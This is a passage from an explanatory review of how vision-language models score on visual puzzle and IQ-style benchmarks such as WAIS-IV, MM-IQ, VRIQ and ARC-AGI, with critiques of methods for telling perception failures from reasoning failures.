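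The estimates also depend on which models take part. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a graph of a nerve signal. Answering it requires both the question and the graph, but if most of the models are bad at reading charts, they will fail even with both, and the method may not detect that the combination is useful. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues therefore estimate from each item's content how much information the picture and text provide, then adjust that estimate using the models' answers.

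This method adds little for matrix puzzles, which require the picture. It could be more useful for missing-part puzzles with written options. In AIQ's backpack example, a model might guess the straps without seeing the picture, because they are the most specific option.

### Predicting difficulty with simulated test-takers

Trying out new items on people is slow and expensive, and may leak the items before the real test. Ormerod and Kim, of the American testing organization College Board, therefore trained a model to imitate students. Their August 2026 study used 4,848 four-option mathematics items, some with pictures, and 13.9 million student answers.

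They divided the students into 20 levels of ability, labelled from "Foundational" to "Elite mastery". They then gave Qwen3.5-9B an item, its correct answer and one of these labels, and trained it to predict what share of students at that level would choose each option. From the predictions for all 20 levels, they could calculate the item's difficulty, discrimination and guessing parameters without giving the item to anyone.

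The researchers tested this on 730 items made from templates not used in training. The table shows the correlation between the predictions and the values from real students' answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. MetaMath is a language model they trained to predict the parameters directly from the text.

| Parameter | Simulated students (Qwen3.5-9B) | Direct prediction (MetaMath) |
|---|---|---|
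| Difficulty (b) | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Guessing (c) | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Discrimination (a) | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Simulating students worked well for estimating difficulty but not discrimination. It probably helped with guessing because the model had learned which wrong answers tempt weaker students. Even for difficulty, the typical error was 0.55 on the ability scale. The College Board researchers sort items into five bands from very easy to very hard, and the middle three are each 0.5 to 0.6 wide, so a typical error could easily put an item in the wrong band.

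The same approach might work for visual puzzles, but someone would first have to collect many human answers to similar puzzles. It would also predict what is hard for people, which may not be what is hard for models.

### Is what is hard for people hard for models?

The five categories in *VISUALPUZZLES* suggest that test makers would often be wrong to use human results to set the difficulty for models, because people and models don't always find the same items hard. The table shows the median human score and the scores of two models from early 2025.

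| Category | People (%) | o4-mini (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90 | 46 | 37 |
| Algorithmic | 88 | 65 | 65 |
| Deductive | 80 | 76 | 65 |
| Analogical | 66 | 69 | 48 |
| Inductive | 50 | 33 | 27 |

People, o4-mini and Claude all did worst on inductive puzzles, but spatial puzzles were the easiest category for people and the second hardest for both models. Across the five categories, the rank correlation with people is only about 0.1 for o4-mini and 0.3 for Claude. Five categories are too few for a precise estimate, and newer models may show a different pattern, but the difference between people and models on spatial puzzles is large. None of the nine leading commercial models in Song and colleagues' main comparison scored above 46% on spatial puzzles.

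*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports much better agreement for two newer models. The rank correlation with people was +0.72 for GPT-5 and +0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, close to the median of 0.79 between pairs of people. The correlation was near zero or negative for the other eight models. The study concludes that only the top two models have human-like sensitivity to difficulty.

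These figures seem to cover ten versions of two other tests, not matrix puzzles. The paper doesn't say exactly what it ranked, but the human part of the study and the reported statistics both point to these ten. Six were versions of a spatial memory test, in which the solver searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones. The other four were versions of a card-sorting test, in which the solver must discover a matching rule that changes without warning. The versions differed in difficulty and in whether they used text, pictures or both. Only 11 people took part, all aged 18 to 29.

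The way the tests are scored may explain most of the agreement. In card sorting, solvers usually discover a rule change by getting an answer wrong, so even an excellent solver will probably lose points. People's average scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 on the four card-sorting versions and from 0.84 to 0.96 on the six spatial ones. If a model also scored lower on every card-sorting version than on every spatial one, but its results were otherwise in random order, its expected rank correlation with people would be about 0.73, almost the same as GPT-5's. Several weaker models scored close to zero on the spatial test with pictures, which would be enough to produce a low or negative correlation. The correlations may therefore show little more than which models could do the spatial test.

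For matrix puzzles, the same study reports how each model did on RAVEN's seven layouts, with 20 puzzles per layout. The table shows the average for all ten models. Guessing would score 12.5%.

| Layout | Separate parts | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two grid | 1 | 30.5 |
| Three-by-three grid | 1 | 30.0 |
| One shape in the centre | 1 | 28.5 |
| One shape inside another | 2 | 24.0 |
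| One shape above another | 2 | 24.0 |
| Two-by-two grid inside a larger shape | 2 | 21.5 |
| Two shapes side by side | 2 | 17.0 |

A layout with two parts has two sets of rules to find. Models averaged 30% on one-part layouts and 22% on two-part ones, and eight of the ten did better with one part. Carpenter and colleagues' account of human difficulty would predict lower scores on two-part layouts. The difference was largest for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 58% with one part and 26% with two. The number of shapes seems to matter less, since models did better on grids of up to nine shapes than on two shapes side by side.

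This is only indirect evidence that people and models find the same matrices hard, because the study doesn't give human results for each layout. Many of the models' scores were also close to chance, and RAVEN's flawed answer options may make the correct answer easier to guess in some layouts than in others. A better test would give the same matrices to people and models and compare the pass rates for each matrix.

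## How well do current models do?

Vision-language models have improved quickly on these puzzles, but unevenly. In 2024 most scored at the bottom of the human range. By mid-2026 the best model on one broad test averaged 71% on abstract puzzles, compared with 90% for people. Two other leading models still did no better than guessing on some formats.

### The 2024 models on the Wechsler test

The earliest scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave WAIS-IV subtests to six models that could accept images as input. The average person scores 100 on an index and 10 on a subtest.

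| Model | Verbal index | Perceptual index | Matrix Reasoning | Visual Puzzles | Figure Weights | Picture Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 58 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 52 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 81 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

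In Visual Puzzles, the solver chooses the pieces that fit together to make a given shape. The perceptual index combines this subtest with Matrix Reasoning and Figure Weights, so Picture Completion doesn't affect it. (The 2026 paper by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues swaps the perceptual indexes of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, but the subtest scores fit the 2024 figures.)

Five of the six models scored between 50 and 58 on the perceptual index, below the 1st percentile. Their verbal indexes were 64 to 89 points higher. Only about 0.2% of the norm sample had a gap that large.

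Claude 3.5 Sonnet's index of 81 puts it at the 10th percentile, but its scores on the three subtests in the index vary widely. It was at the 50th percentile on Figure Weights, the 25th on Matrix Reasoning and the 0.4th on Visual Puzzles. Its Visual Puzzles score was almost five points below its average for the three, a gap seen in about 1% of people. A person with an index of 81 is normally somewhat weak at visual problems in general, whereas Claude's weakness was mostly in Visual Puzzles. On Picture Completion, which is not part of the index, Claude was at the 0.1th percentile, like every other model.

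Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8 on Matrix Reasoning and 10 on Figure Weights, while its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, scored 1 on both. These scores, from the researchers' own table, are some evidence against their suggestion that better training might not close the gap between verbal and visual performance, and that models might need separate, specialized designs for vision.

### Near chance in early 2025

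Models did similarly badly on a larger test a few months later. *MM-IQ* (Cai, Yang and Hu, 2025) collected 2,710 four-option puzzles, mostly from China's national civil service examination, and sorted them into eight kinds, such as logical operations, symmetry and rotation. Guessing would score 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the seven models tested, with 27.5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored 26.9%, as did QVQ-72B-Preview, an early model trained to reason at length about images.

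With so many items, luck alone would rarely move a score by more than 1.6 points, so Claude's result was probably slightly better than pure guessing. A solver that guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer would have to know the answers to about 3% of the puzzles to score 27.5%.

People averaged 51.3% on *MM-IQ*, which by the same reasoning means they knew about 35% of the answers. The puzzles are hard, so a model could match the human average while getting almost half of them wrong. Similarly, Song and colleagues found that the median person scored 50% on inductive puzzles, some of which came from the same examination.

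Models did best on puzzles with everyday objects. One such puzzle has a row of things to wear, a row of audio and video equipment, and a third row to complete. GPT-4o solved 50% of the everyday-object puzzles, and people solved 66%. Judging from the percentages, there were only 38 of these puzzles, so the figures are rough, but GPT-4o's score is well above chance. These puzzles depend partly on knowledge of what objects are for, which models had plenty of.

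### Matrix puzzles across six Gemini models

The AIQ Benchmark shows how much changed after that. The table lists the Gemini models' results, from oldest to newest, on the benchmark's matrix subtest, Pattern Completion.

| Model | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy (%) | 95% confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 13 | 28.9 | 17.8–42.2 |
| 1.5 Pro | 16 | 35.6 | 22.2–51.1 |
| 2.5 Flash | 24 | 53.3 | 37.8–68.9 |
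| 2.5 Pro | 28 | 62.2 | 46.7–75.6 |
| 3.0 Flash | 38 | 84.4 | 71.1–93.3 |
| 3.1 Pro | 36 | 80.0 | 66.6–88.8 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash's score is within the range expected from guessing, so it may not have solved any of these puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 36 right, a difference too large to plausibly be luck. The largest gain, ten items, came between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, when accuracy on the scale-balancing pictures also jumped. Gemini 3.1 Pro got two fewer items right than 3.0 Flash, which is too small a drop to be evidence of a decline.

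Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also tested OpenAI models, from o1 to GPT-5.4, and report that these models' visual scores improved in a similarly uneven way. The trend therefore isn't limited to Google's models.

### What an odds ratio of 52 means

In the AIQ results, the odds ratio between the newest and oldest Gemini models is 52. This estimate comes from the same mixed-effects model used to estimate how much the items vary in difficulty.

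An odds ratio of 52 means that Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering a given item correctly are 52 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If 1.5 Flash has a 10% chance on an item, its odds are about 0.11, so 3.1 Pro's odds are about 5.8, which is an 85% chance. If 1.5 Flash has a 50% chance, 3.1 Pro has a 98% chance.

The number of right answers rose from 284 to 406 out of 428, which is a big improvement but much smaller than the estimated 52-fold increase in the odds of a right answer. Odds grow very quickly as accuracy approaches 100%, because they are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. This is also why the researchers can describe the increase in the odds as "near-exponential" even though the later gains in accuracy were modest. The 52-fold estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval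 from 27 to 101.

The mixed model estimates a single improvement for all nine subtests, and 295 of the 428 items have no picture, so the estimate is not a measure of visual ability. Separating the items with pictures from those without gives a clearer result.

| Items | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Without pictures (295) | 233 right (79%) | 293 right (99%) |
| With pictures (133) | 51 right (38%) | 113 right (85%) |

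Correct answers on the visual items more than doubled, but those items still account for 20 of the newest model's 22 mistakes. Nine of those 20 are in Pattern Completion.

Even a single odds ratio for the visual items would hide large differences between puzzle types. The ratio calculated directly from the right and wrong answers is about 10 for Pattern Completion, 3.5 for the missing-part puzzles and 86 for the scale-balancing pictures. Ratios calculated this way tend to be lower than those from a mixed model, because they lump easy and hard items together. Gemini 3.1 Pro made only one mistake on the scale-balancing pictures, and a second would have halved the ratio of 86, so plain accuracy is a better guide to progress here.

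### A broader test of the 2026 models

There are few AIQ matrices, and they have no human scores. The current version of *VRIQ* has 1,391 four-option puzzles in five categories and compares models, including leading ones from three companies, with people.

| Category | What the solver does | Abstract items | Natural-image items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix Prediction | Fills the empty cell of a grid | 141 | 146 |
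| Odd One Out | Finds the picture that breaks a shared rule | 106 | 149 |
| Sequence Completion | Chooses what comes next | 133 | 100 |
| Figure Rotation | Works out how something looks when turned | 198 | 97 |
| 3D Visualization | Answers questions about solid objects | 210 | 111 |
| Total | | 788 | 603 |

The abstract puzzles use geometric shapes. Some are altered versions of puzzles from public aptitude tests and civil service examinations, and the researchers wrote the rest. The natural-image puzzles use real objects and scenes. For example, one sequence shows a frog's egg, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs, and the correct answer is the adult frog.

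The researchers tested 21 models. They grouped 17 of them as "non-frontier" models, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table compares this group's average with the scores of the three strongest models, which were the latest from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI at the time. The remaining model, o3, took part in a separate experiment with image-editing tools. Each overall average gives the five categories equal weight.

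| Category | Images | 17 older or smaller models (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Claude Opus 5 (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix Prediction | Abstract | 28.9 | 60.3 | 46.1 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| | Natural | 46.0 | 89.7 | 86.3 | 80.1 | 96.7 |
| Odd One Out | Abstract | 25.5 | 30.2 | 60.4 | 65.1 | 91.7 |
| | Natural | 44.3 | 96.0 | 89.9 | 79.9 | 98.3 |
| Sequence Completion | Abstract | 25.9 | 25.6 | 27.8 | 79.7 | 93.3 |
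| | Natural | 44.3 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 98.3 |
| Figure Rotation | Abstract | 25.8 | 55.1 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 93.3 |
| | Natural | 35.2 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 35.1 | 98.3 |
| 3D Visualization | Abstract | 28.1 | 35.2 | 23.8 | 44.8 | 85.0 |
| | Natural | 36.7 | 55.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 96.7 |
| Average | Abstract | 26.8 | 41.3 | 47.0 | 70.9 | 90.3 |
| | Natural | 41.3 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 67.0 | 97.7 |

The older and smaller models did barely better than guessing on abstract puzzles, as did the models tested on *MM-IQ*. Even the best of the 17, GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, averaged 35.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about twice that.

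### Where the leading models differ

The three leading models have different strengths. Claude Opus 5 scored 77% on abstract rotation but was at chance on abstract sequences, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14 points higher than Claude on abstract matrices but 30 points lower on abstract odd-one-out puzzles. Solid objects were the only puzzle type on which all three did poorly, with no score above 55% for either kind of image.

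The kind of image matters at least as much as the kind of puzzle. Gemini found the odd one out 96% of the time among everyday objects and 30% among abstract figures. Gemini's overall average was 37 points higher on natural images than on abstract ones, and Claude's was 30 points higher.

Models may do better on the natural-image puzzles partly because those puzzles are easier. The two sets were matched by category, not puzzle by puzzle, and people also scored 7 points higher on natural images. People were already above 90% on the abstract puzzles, so they had little room to improve. Prior knowledge probably helps models too. A model trained on text about frogs can complete the tadpole sequence without inferring any rule, but it has no such knowledge to use on a row of unfamiliar shapes.

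Unlike the other two models, GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly lower average on natural images than on abstract ones. This is entirely due to its 35% on natural-image rotation, where the others scored 74% and 80%. Without that category, all three models average between 75% and 78% on natural images.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and o3 (without tools) all scored 40.2% on natural-image rotation, or 39 of 97 puzzles. Five models of such different strength are very unlikely to tie by coincidence. They may all have kept choosing the same option, which happened to be correct in 39 puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol got 34 right in each of two runs, so it may have done something similar. If so, its score is weak evidence of whether it can rotate a real object.

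### How firm is the comparison with people?

The human scores come from 20 unpaid volunteers aged 18 to 55, with mixed academic backgrounds. Each answered 30 puzzles, with no time limit or practice items. Together they covered 300 of the 1,391 puzzles, 30 from each category and image type, and two people answered each puzzle. Each human score for a single category in the table is therefore based on 60 answers.

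The human results are enough to show that people are much better than the models overall, but not to measure small gaps. On abstract matrices, people got 53 of 60 right. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 78% to 94%. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is 73% to 86%. The 8-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the best model may already be about as good as the volunteers on this format. The same is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro on odd-one-out puzzles with everyday objects. On abstract 3D puzzles, the 40-point gap between people and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

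The volunteers also weren't a representative sample of the population, which a test with norms would require. They averaged 90%, while the human average in *MM-IQ* was 51%, which shows how much such averages depend on the puzzles and the people solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol's 71% is well below the volunteers' average, but it can't be compared with the 51% because *MM-IQ* uses different puzzles.

The models' confidence intervals extend 3 to 10 points either side of each category score and roughly 3 points either side of the averages. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on abstract puzzles is therefore not due to which puzzles were in the test, but its 5-point lead over Claude on abstract odd-one-out puzzles might be, since the two intervals overlap almost completely.

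### Did the models get an equal chance?

Confidence intervals don't account for differences in how the researchers ran the models, and the difference in output limits could matter a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 16,384 tokens per puzzle, while the shared test script limited the other commercial models to 1,024, or around 750 words. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often reason at length before answering. If the limit included this reasoning, it could have cut them off partway through the harder puzzles.

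GPT-5-mini's scores also suggest that the limit lowered some results. The model is newer than GPT-4o and, unlike GPT-4o, reasons before it answers, yet it averaged 24.6% on abstract puzzles, compared with GPT-4o's 30.3%. The limit can't have ruined scores in every category, since Claude scored 77% on abstract rotation, but long sequences of shapes may need more working than a single rotation. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the other two may therefore be partly due to the test settings.

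The settings probably also lowered the scores of some of the 17 older or smaller models. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning turned off, and the open models were limited to 512 tokens. The 17 models averaged 27%, which may understate what some of them could do.

More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's average on abstract puzzles rose only from 67.3% at medium reasoning effort to 70.9% at high effort. Its accuracy rose by 15 points on abstract sequences but fell from 85% to 80% on abstract matrices. Each setting had only one run, so some of these changes may be random.

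The researchers also shrank each image to at most 250,000 pixels, the size of a 500-by-500 square. If a three-by-three matrix and its four options filled that square evenly, each panel would be about 140 pixels wide. That is enough to show a large triangle clearly but may be too small for a cluster of small dots.

Scores can differ as much between benchmarks as between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80% on AIQ's matrices, 60% on the abstract matrices in *VRIQ* and 90% on those with natural images. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged about 40% across RAVEN's seven layouts in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. The number of answer options explains little of this variation, since the four scores are still 75%, 47%, 86% and 31% after the same rough correction for guessing as before.

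### Grid puzzles and the newest models

AI systems have made faster progress on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. As in a matrix puzzle, the solver has to find an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples, but it has to produce the whole answer instead of choosing an option. The systems also receive the grids as lists of numbers, so they don't have to read a picture. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on a private set of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed it in the results of 4 December, with a top score of 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier. These were systems built for the contest, not general models answering a single question. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3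 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one in which several agents write programs to transform the grids, test them and revise the results. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which is separate from the private one. The results are strong evidence that AI can find new abstract rules when it gets the input in a convenient form and can check its own work, but they don't show that it can do so from an image.

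General models newer than those in *VRIQ* have been tested on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles, which puts them in interactive environments where they have to discover the rules and the goal for themselves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table shows the December scores that Faisal reports for two set-ups. In the standard one, ARC Prize runs every model with the same supporting software. In the other, the model's developer supplies the software, which for GPT-6.2 Astra carries the model's reasoning over from one move to the next.

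| Model | Standard set-up (%) | Developer's software (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The same model can gain 30 or even 48 points from a change in the surrounding software, which makes the token limits in *VRIQ* look more important. ARC-AGI-3 depends on planning, memory and exploration, so its scores can't be converted into scores on matrices or odd-one-out puzzles, but they make it likely that the newest models would beat *VRIQ*'s figures from mid-2026. Some visual weaknesses remain despite progress on reasoning. In October 2026, the best of the nine recent models Luo and colleagues tested still overlooked 30% of the missing parts.

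## When a model fails, did it misread the picture or miss the rule?

A model can get a matrix puzzle wrong because it misread a panel, because it didn't find the rule, or because it found the rule and applied it badly. Accuracy alone can't separate these cases. Suppose one model reads every puzzle perfectly but finds the rule in only half of them, while another always finds the rule but misreads half of the puzzles. If both guess among four options on the remaining half, both will score about 63%, even though the first needs better reasoning and the second needs better vision.

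A mistake in reading the picture can also look like a mistake in reasoning. If the panels in a row have 4, 5 and 6 shapes and a model counts 5, 5 and 6, no simple rule fits, so the model may invent a complicated one. Its written working will look like bad reasoning, although the original mistake was in counting. The reverse can happen when a model settles on a rule too early and then reports seeing whatever the rule predicts.

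Researchers have two ways of trying to tell whether a model misread the picture or missed the rule. They ask it extra questions about what the picture shows, or they help it with one part of the task and check whether it can do the rest.

### Asking about the picture separately

In *MARVEL*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added four questions about the picture to each of 770 four-option puzzles. Three ask for the number of panels in the puzzle, among the answer options and in total. The fourth is about a detail that matters for the rule, such as whether the left half of option 4 has two circles or three. They also calculated a stricter score that gives credit only if a model answers every question about a puzzle correctly, so a lucky guess at the solution earns no credit if the model misread the panels.

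The ten models did no better than guessing on the puzzles. Commercial models averaged 25.7% and open models 24.0%, while people averaged 69%. One model, BLIP-2, chose option 1 every time. The models also scored close to chance on questions about visual details. When Jiang and colleagues added written descriptions of the pictures, however, commercial models such as GPT-4V understood the patterns about as well as people did. The researchers concluded that weak perception was limiting these models.

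Those models are long out of date, but the method's weaknesses still matter. The question about details covers only one answer option, so a model can get it right and still misread the rest of the puzzle. The question also has only two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. It also directs the model to the relevant place. Someone solving the puzzle unaided has to notice that the circles in the left half matter, and whether that counts as seeing or reasoning is debatable.

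The first version of *VRIQ*, from February 2026, added a separate test of reasoning. For each puzzle, the researchers wrote some simple questions about the picture, such as how many red circles it shows, and one question entirely in words. The question in words gave the necessary facts and the rule (for example, that each element turns clockwise by 45 degrees) and asked what the missing picture should be. The researchers used the answers to classify each puzzle that a model had failed.

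| Type of failure | Questions about the picture | Question in words | Average share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception only | At least one wrong | Right | 56 |
| Reasoning only | All right | Wrong | 1 |
| Both | At least one wrong | Wrong | 43 |

The averages cover GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The unrounded percentages imply 55 failures per model, or 275 in total, of which only three were due to reasoning alone. The researchers concluded that models face "an almost entirely perceptual bottleneck".

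That conclusion doesn't follow from the results. A failure counts as purely a reasoning failure only if the model gets every question about the picture right, which these models seldom did. They got 74% of the questions about counting wrong, 60% of those about shape, and 58% of those about position. If a puzzle had one question of each kind and the errors were independent, a model would get all three right about 4% of the time. Hardly any failures could then count as purely reasoning failures, even if the models reasoned terribly.

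The question in words is a better guide to reasoning, and the models got it wrong in 44% of the failures. It gives the model the correct facts, so a misreading of the picture can't affect the answer. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that misreadings probably led to the reasoning mistakes in the "both" group. The question also gives the rule, so it doesn't test whether the model can find it, the hardest step in most matrix puzzles. If models fail so many of these questions, they have a serious problem with reasoning as well as perception.

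### Giving hints

Researchers can also give a model part of the solution. In *PuzzleVQA* (2024), an early diagnostic benchmark, Chia, Toh and colleagues first added a correct description of the picture and then revealed the rule. A model that needs only the description to solve the puzzle had probably misread the picture, while one that also needs the rule probably had trouble finding it. The list of edits in VisAnalog, the test of photographs with chains of changes, works on the same principle.

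The weakness of staged hints is that revealing the rule also helps with perception. A model that knows the number of shapes goes up by one can ignore colour and size, and can correct a miscount that doesn't fit the rule. Some of the improvement at the last stage may therefore come from reading the picture better.

A milder hint lists the kinds of rule that might apply, without saying which one does. The NeuroCognition benchmark, from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (March 2026), tests this hint on ten models. For picture puzzles, the hint includes the five types of rule that Carpenter and colleagues found in Raven's advanced test.

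These hints made no significant difference on average. The p-value, the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the hints had no effect, was 0.67 for picture puzzles, 0.18 for text puzzles with answer options, and 0.45 for text puzzles in which the model writes its own answer. Researchers usually call a result significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

The researchers infer that the models struggle with the abstract reasoning itself, not with knowing which patterns to consider. But the models may already know the usual rules of Raven's matrices from their training, in which case the list adds nothing. And a model that misreads the shapes can't check any rule against them, so the result for picture puzzles could also mean that perception is the main problem. The experiment tested only ten models, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

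### Replacing the picture with words

A more direct approach removes the need for vision, as when researchers described the scales in words instead of drawing them. NeuroCognition has 140 picture matrices from RAVEN and 200 text matrices, whose cells contain strings of characters. In a text matrix, the strings might get longer by a fixed amount along each row, or every string in a column might have an even number of vowels. In some versions the model picks from eight options. In others it writes the missing string, and a program checks whether the string obeys the rules.

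| Model | Text, eight options (%) | Text, own answer (%) | Pictures, eight options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0 | 60.5 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.5 | 46.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 56.0 | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0 | 38.5 | 20.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.5 | 49.5 | 10.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0 | 55.5 | 8.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.0 | 41.0 | 20.7 |
| GLM 4.6V | 32.0 | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| GLM 4.5V | 3.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
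| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.5 | 57.0 | 49.3 |
| Average | 47.0 | 42.1 | 24.4 |

Guessing among eight options would score 12.5%. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast with reasoning turned off, because these models otherwise reasoned for so long that they ran out of space to answer.

On matrices, whether a model does better with text than with pictures depends on the model, although the researchers describe the advantage on text as consistent. All seven commercial models did much better on text when they had options to choose from. The three open models, GLM 4.6V, GLM 4.5V and Qwen3-VL-235B, did slightly better on pictures.

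The text puzzles use different rules from RAVEN's picture puzzles, and these rules apply to both rows and columns, whereas RAVEN's apply only to rows. Text can also be hard to read, because language models receive it as tokens, not single letters. Miscounting the vowels in a string may therefore be closer to misreading a picture than to missing a rule.

A small trial with nine people suggests that the text puzzles are much harder for people than RAVEN's picture puzzles. The participants did better than chance on the text puzzles, but their accuracy was low, and they rated the mental effort at 6.5 out of 7. The average person gets 81% of the picture puzzles right. Most of the models, however, scored higher on the text puzzles, and that gap could come from the format, the rules or both.

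The researchers also read the models' written reasoning and found recurring errors. Models sometimes invent features or numerical patterns that aren't there, or overlook a simple rule and propose an elaborate one. In one picture puzzle, GPT-5 wrongly stated that all nine positions in a panel were filled and built a theory about laying panels on top of each other, though the real pattern was much simpler. It is hard to tell whether the mistake began with the misreading or with the theory.

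The third error occurs when a model writes its own string. According to the researchers, the model often works out the right constraints but then writes a string that breaks the underlying rule. Their example doesn't fit this description very well, because GPT-5 correctly followed the wrong rule. It decided that the missing string needed six vowels and wrote "aeiOuEsTH", which has six. The correct string needed five lowercase vowels and four capital letters, but GPT-5's string has only four lowercase vowels. The examples are also hand-picked, so they don't show which kind of error is most common.

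Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *VisuRiddles* by presenting the same puzzles as pictures and as descriptions. Their program generates each puzzle along with a precise description that can replace the picture.

| Type of puzzle | GPT-4o, picture (%) | GPT-4o, description (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, picture (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 35 | 62 | 41 | 73 |
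| Style | 32 | 53 | 43 | 83 |
| Attribute | 38 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Position | 36 | 68 | 32 | 79 |
| Spatial | 32 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 15 | 0 | 65 |
| RAVEN matrices | 20 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Average | 27.6 | 57.6 | 30.9 | 73.6 |

(The paper gives GPT-4o's average with descriptions as 60.1%, but the seven scores average 57.6%.)

Yan and colleagues conclude that perception is a primary bottleneck. The large gains support this for most puzzle types, but the experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers deliberately made the generated puzzles easier to reason about than real ones. Both models solved every spatial puzzle from its description, which suggests that little reasoning was left to do. On the RAVEN matrices, however, GPT-4o still failed three quarters of the puzzles with a precise description and Qwen failed almost two thirds, so reading the picture can't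 have been their only problem.

A description can also supply some of the reasoning. One of the generated puzzles uses shapes cut into triangles, some of them filled in. The description numbers the triangles in each shape and lists the filled ones, for example 1, 3 and 5. Someone looking at the picture has to think of treating it as a set of numbered parts. The lists make it much easier to see that the third panel combines the filled triangles of the first two.

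Yan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated puzzles and tested it on 1,000 others, most from real sources. Training on descriptions alone raised its accuracy from 24.6% to 33.3%, while reinforcement learning alone, which rewarded correct answers, raised it only to 29.4%. Training on descriptions and worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, raised it to 46.8%. Learning to describe the pictures therefore accounted for less than half of the 22-point gain, and the rest came only with training in reasoning.

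### Having the model describe the picture

A later version of *VRIQ* asks models for a full description instead of asking about one detail at a time. It uses a set of 209 puzzles called DiagVRIQ, with 98 matrices, 60 sequences and 51 odd-one-out puzzles. The model must first describe every panel and answer option, as if to someone who can't see them, without mentioning the rule. It then reasons and answers in the same reply.

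GPT-5.2 judges the model's description by comparing it with the picture and with a reference description, which GPT-5.2 also drafted and a person checked. The model's description passes if it correctly identifies the objects, the panels and the options. It can pass with minor omissions, and even if it lacks the information needed to solve the puzzle.

If A is a correct answer and D is a correct description, the model's accuracy can be split into two parts:

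P(A) = P(D) P(A | D) + P(not D) P(A | not D)

Here P(D) is the share of descriptions that are correct, and P(A | D) is the share of answers that are correct when the description is correct. The second term is the same calculation for incorrect descriptions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the sum is 0.622 × 0.692 + 0.378 × 0.228, so the model answers about 52% of the puzzles correctly.

The formula is true for any model, whatever causes its mistakes. Learning about the cause requires comparing P(A | D) with P(A | not D). The paper reports P(A | D), and subtracting the answers counted there from the totals gives P(A | not D).

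| Model | Correct descriptions, out of 209 | Right answers after a correct description | Right answers after an incorrect description | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 25 (12%) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 43 of 184 (23%) | 56 (27%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 130 (62%) | 90 of 130 (69%) | 18 of 79 (23%) | 108 (52%) |
| GPT-4o | 193 (92%) | 175 of 193 (91%) | 2 of 16 (13%) | 177 (85%) |
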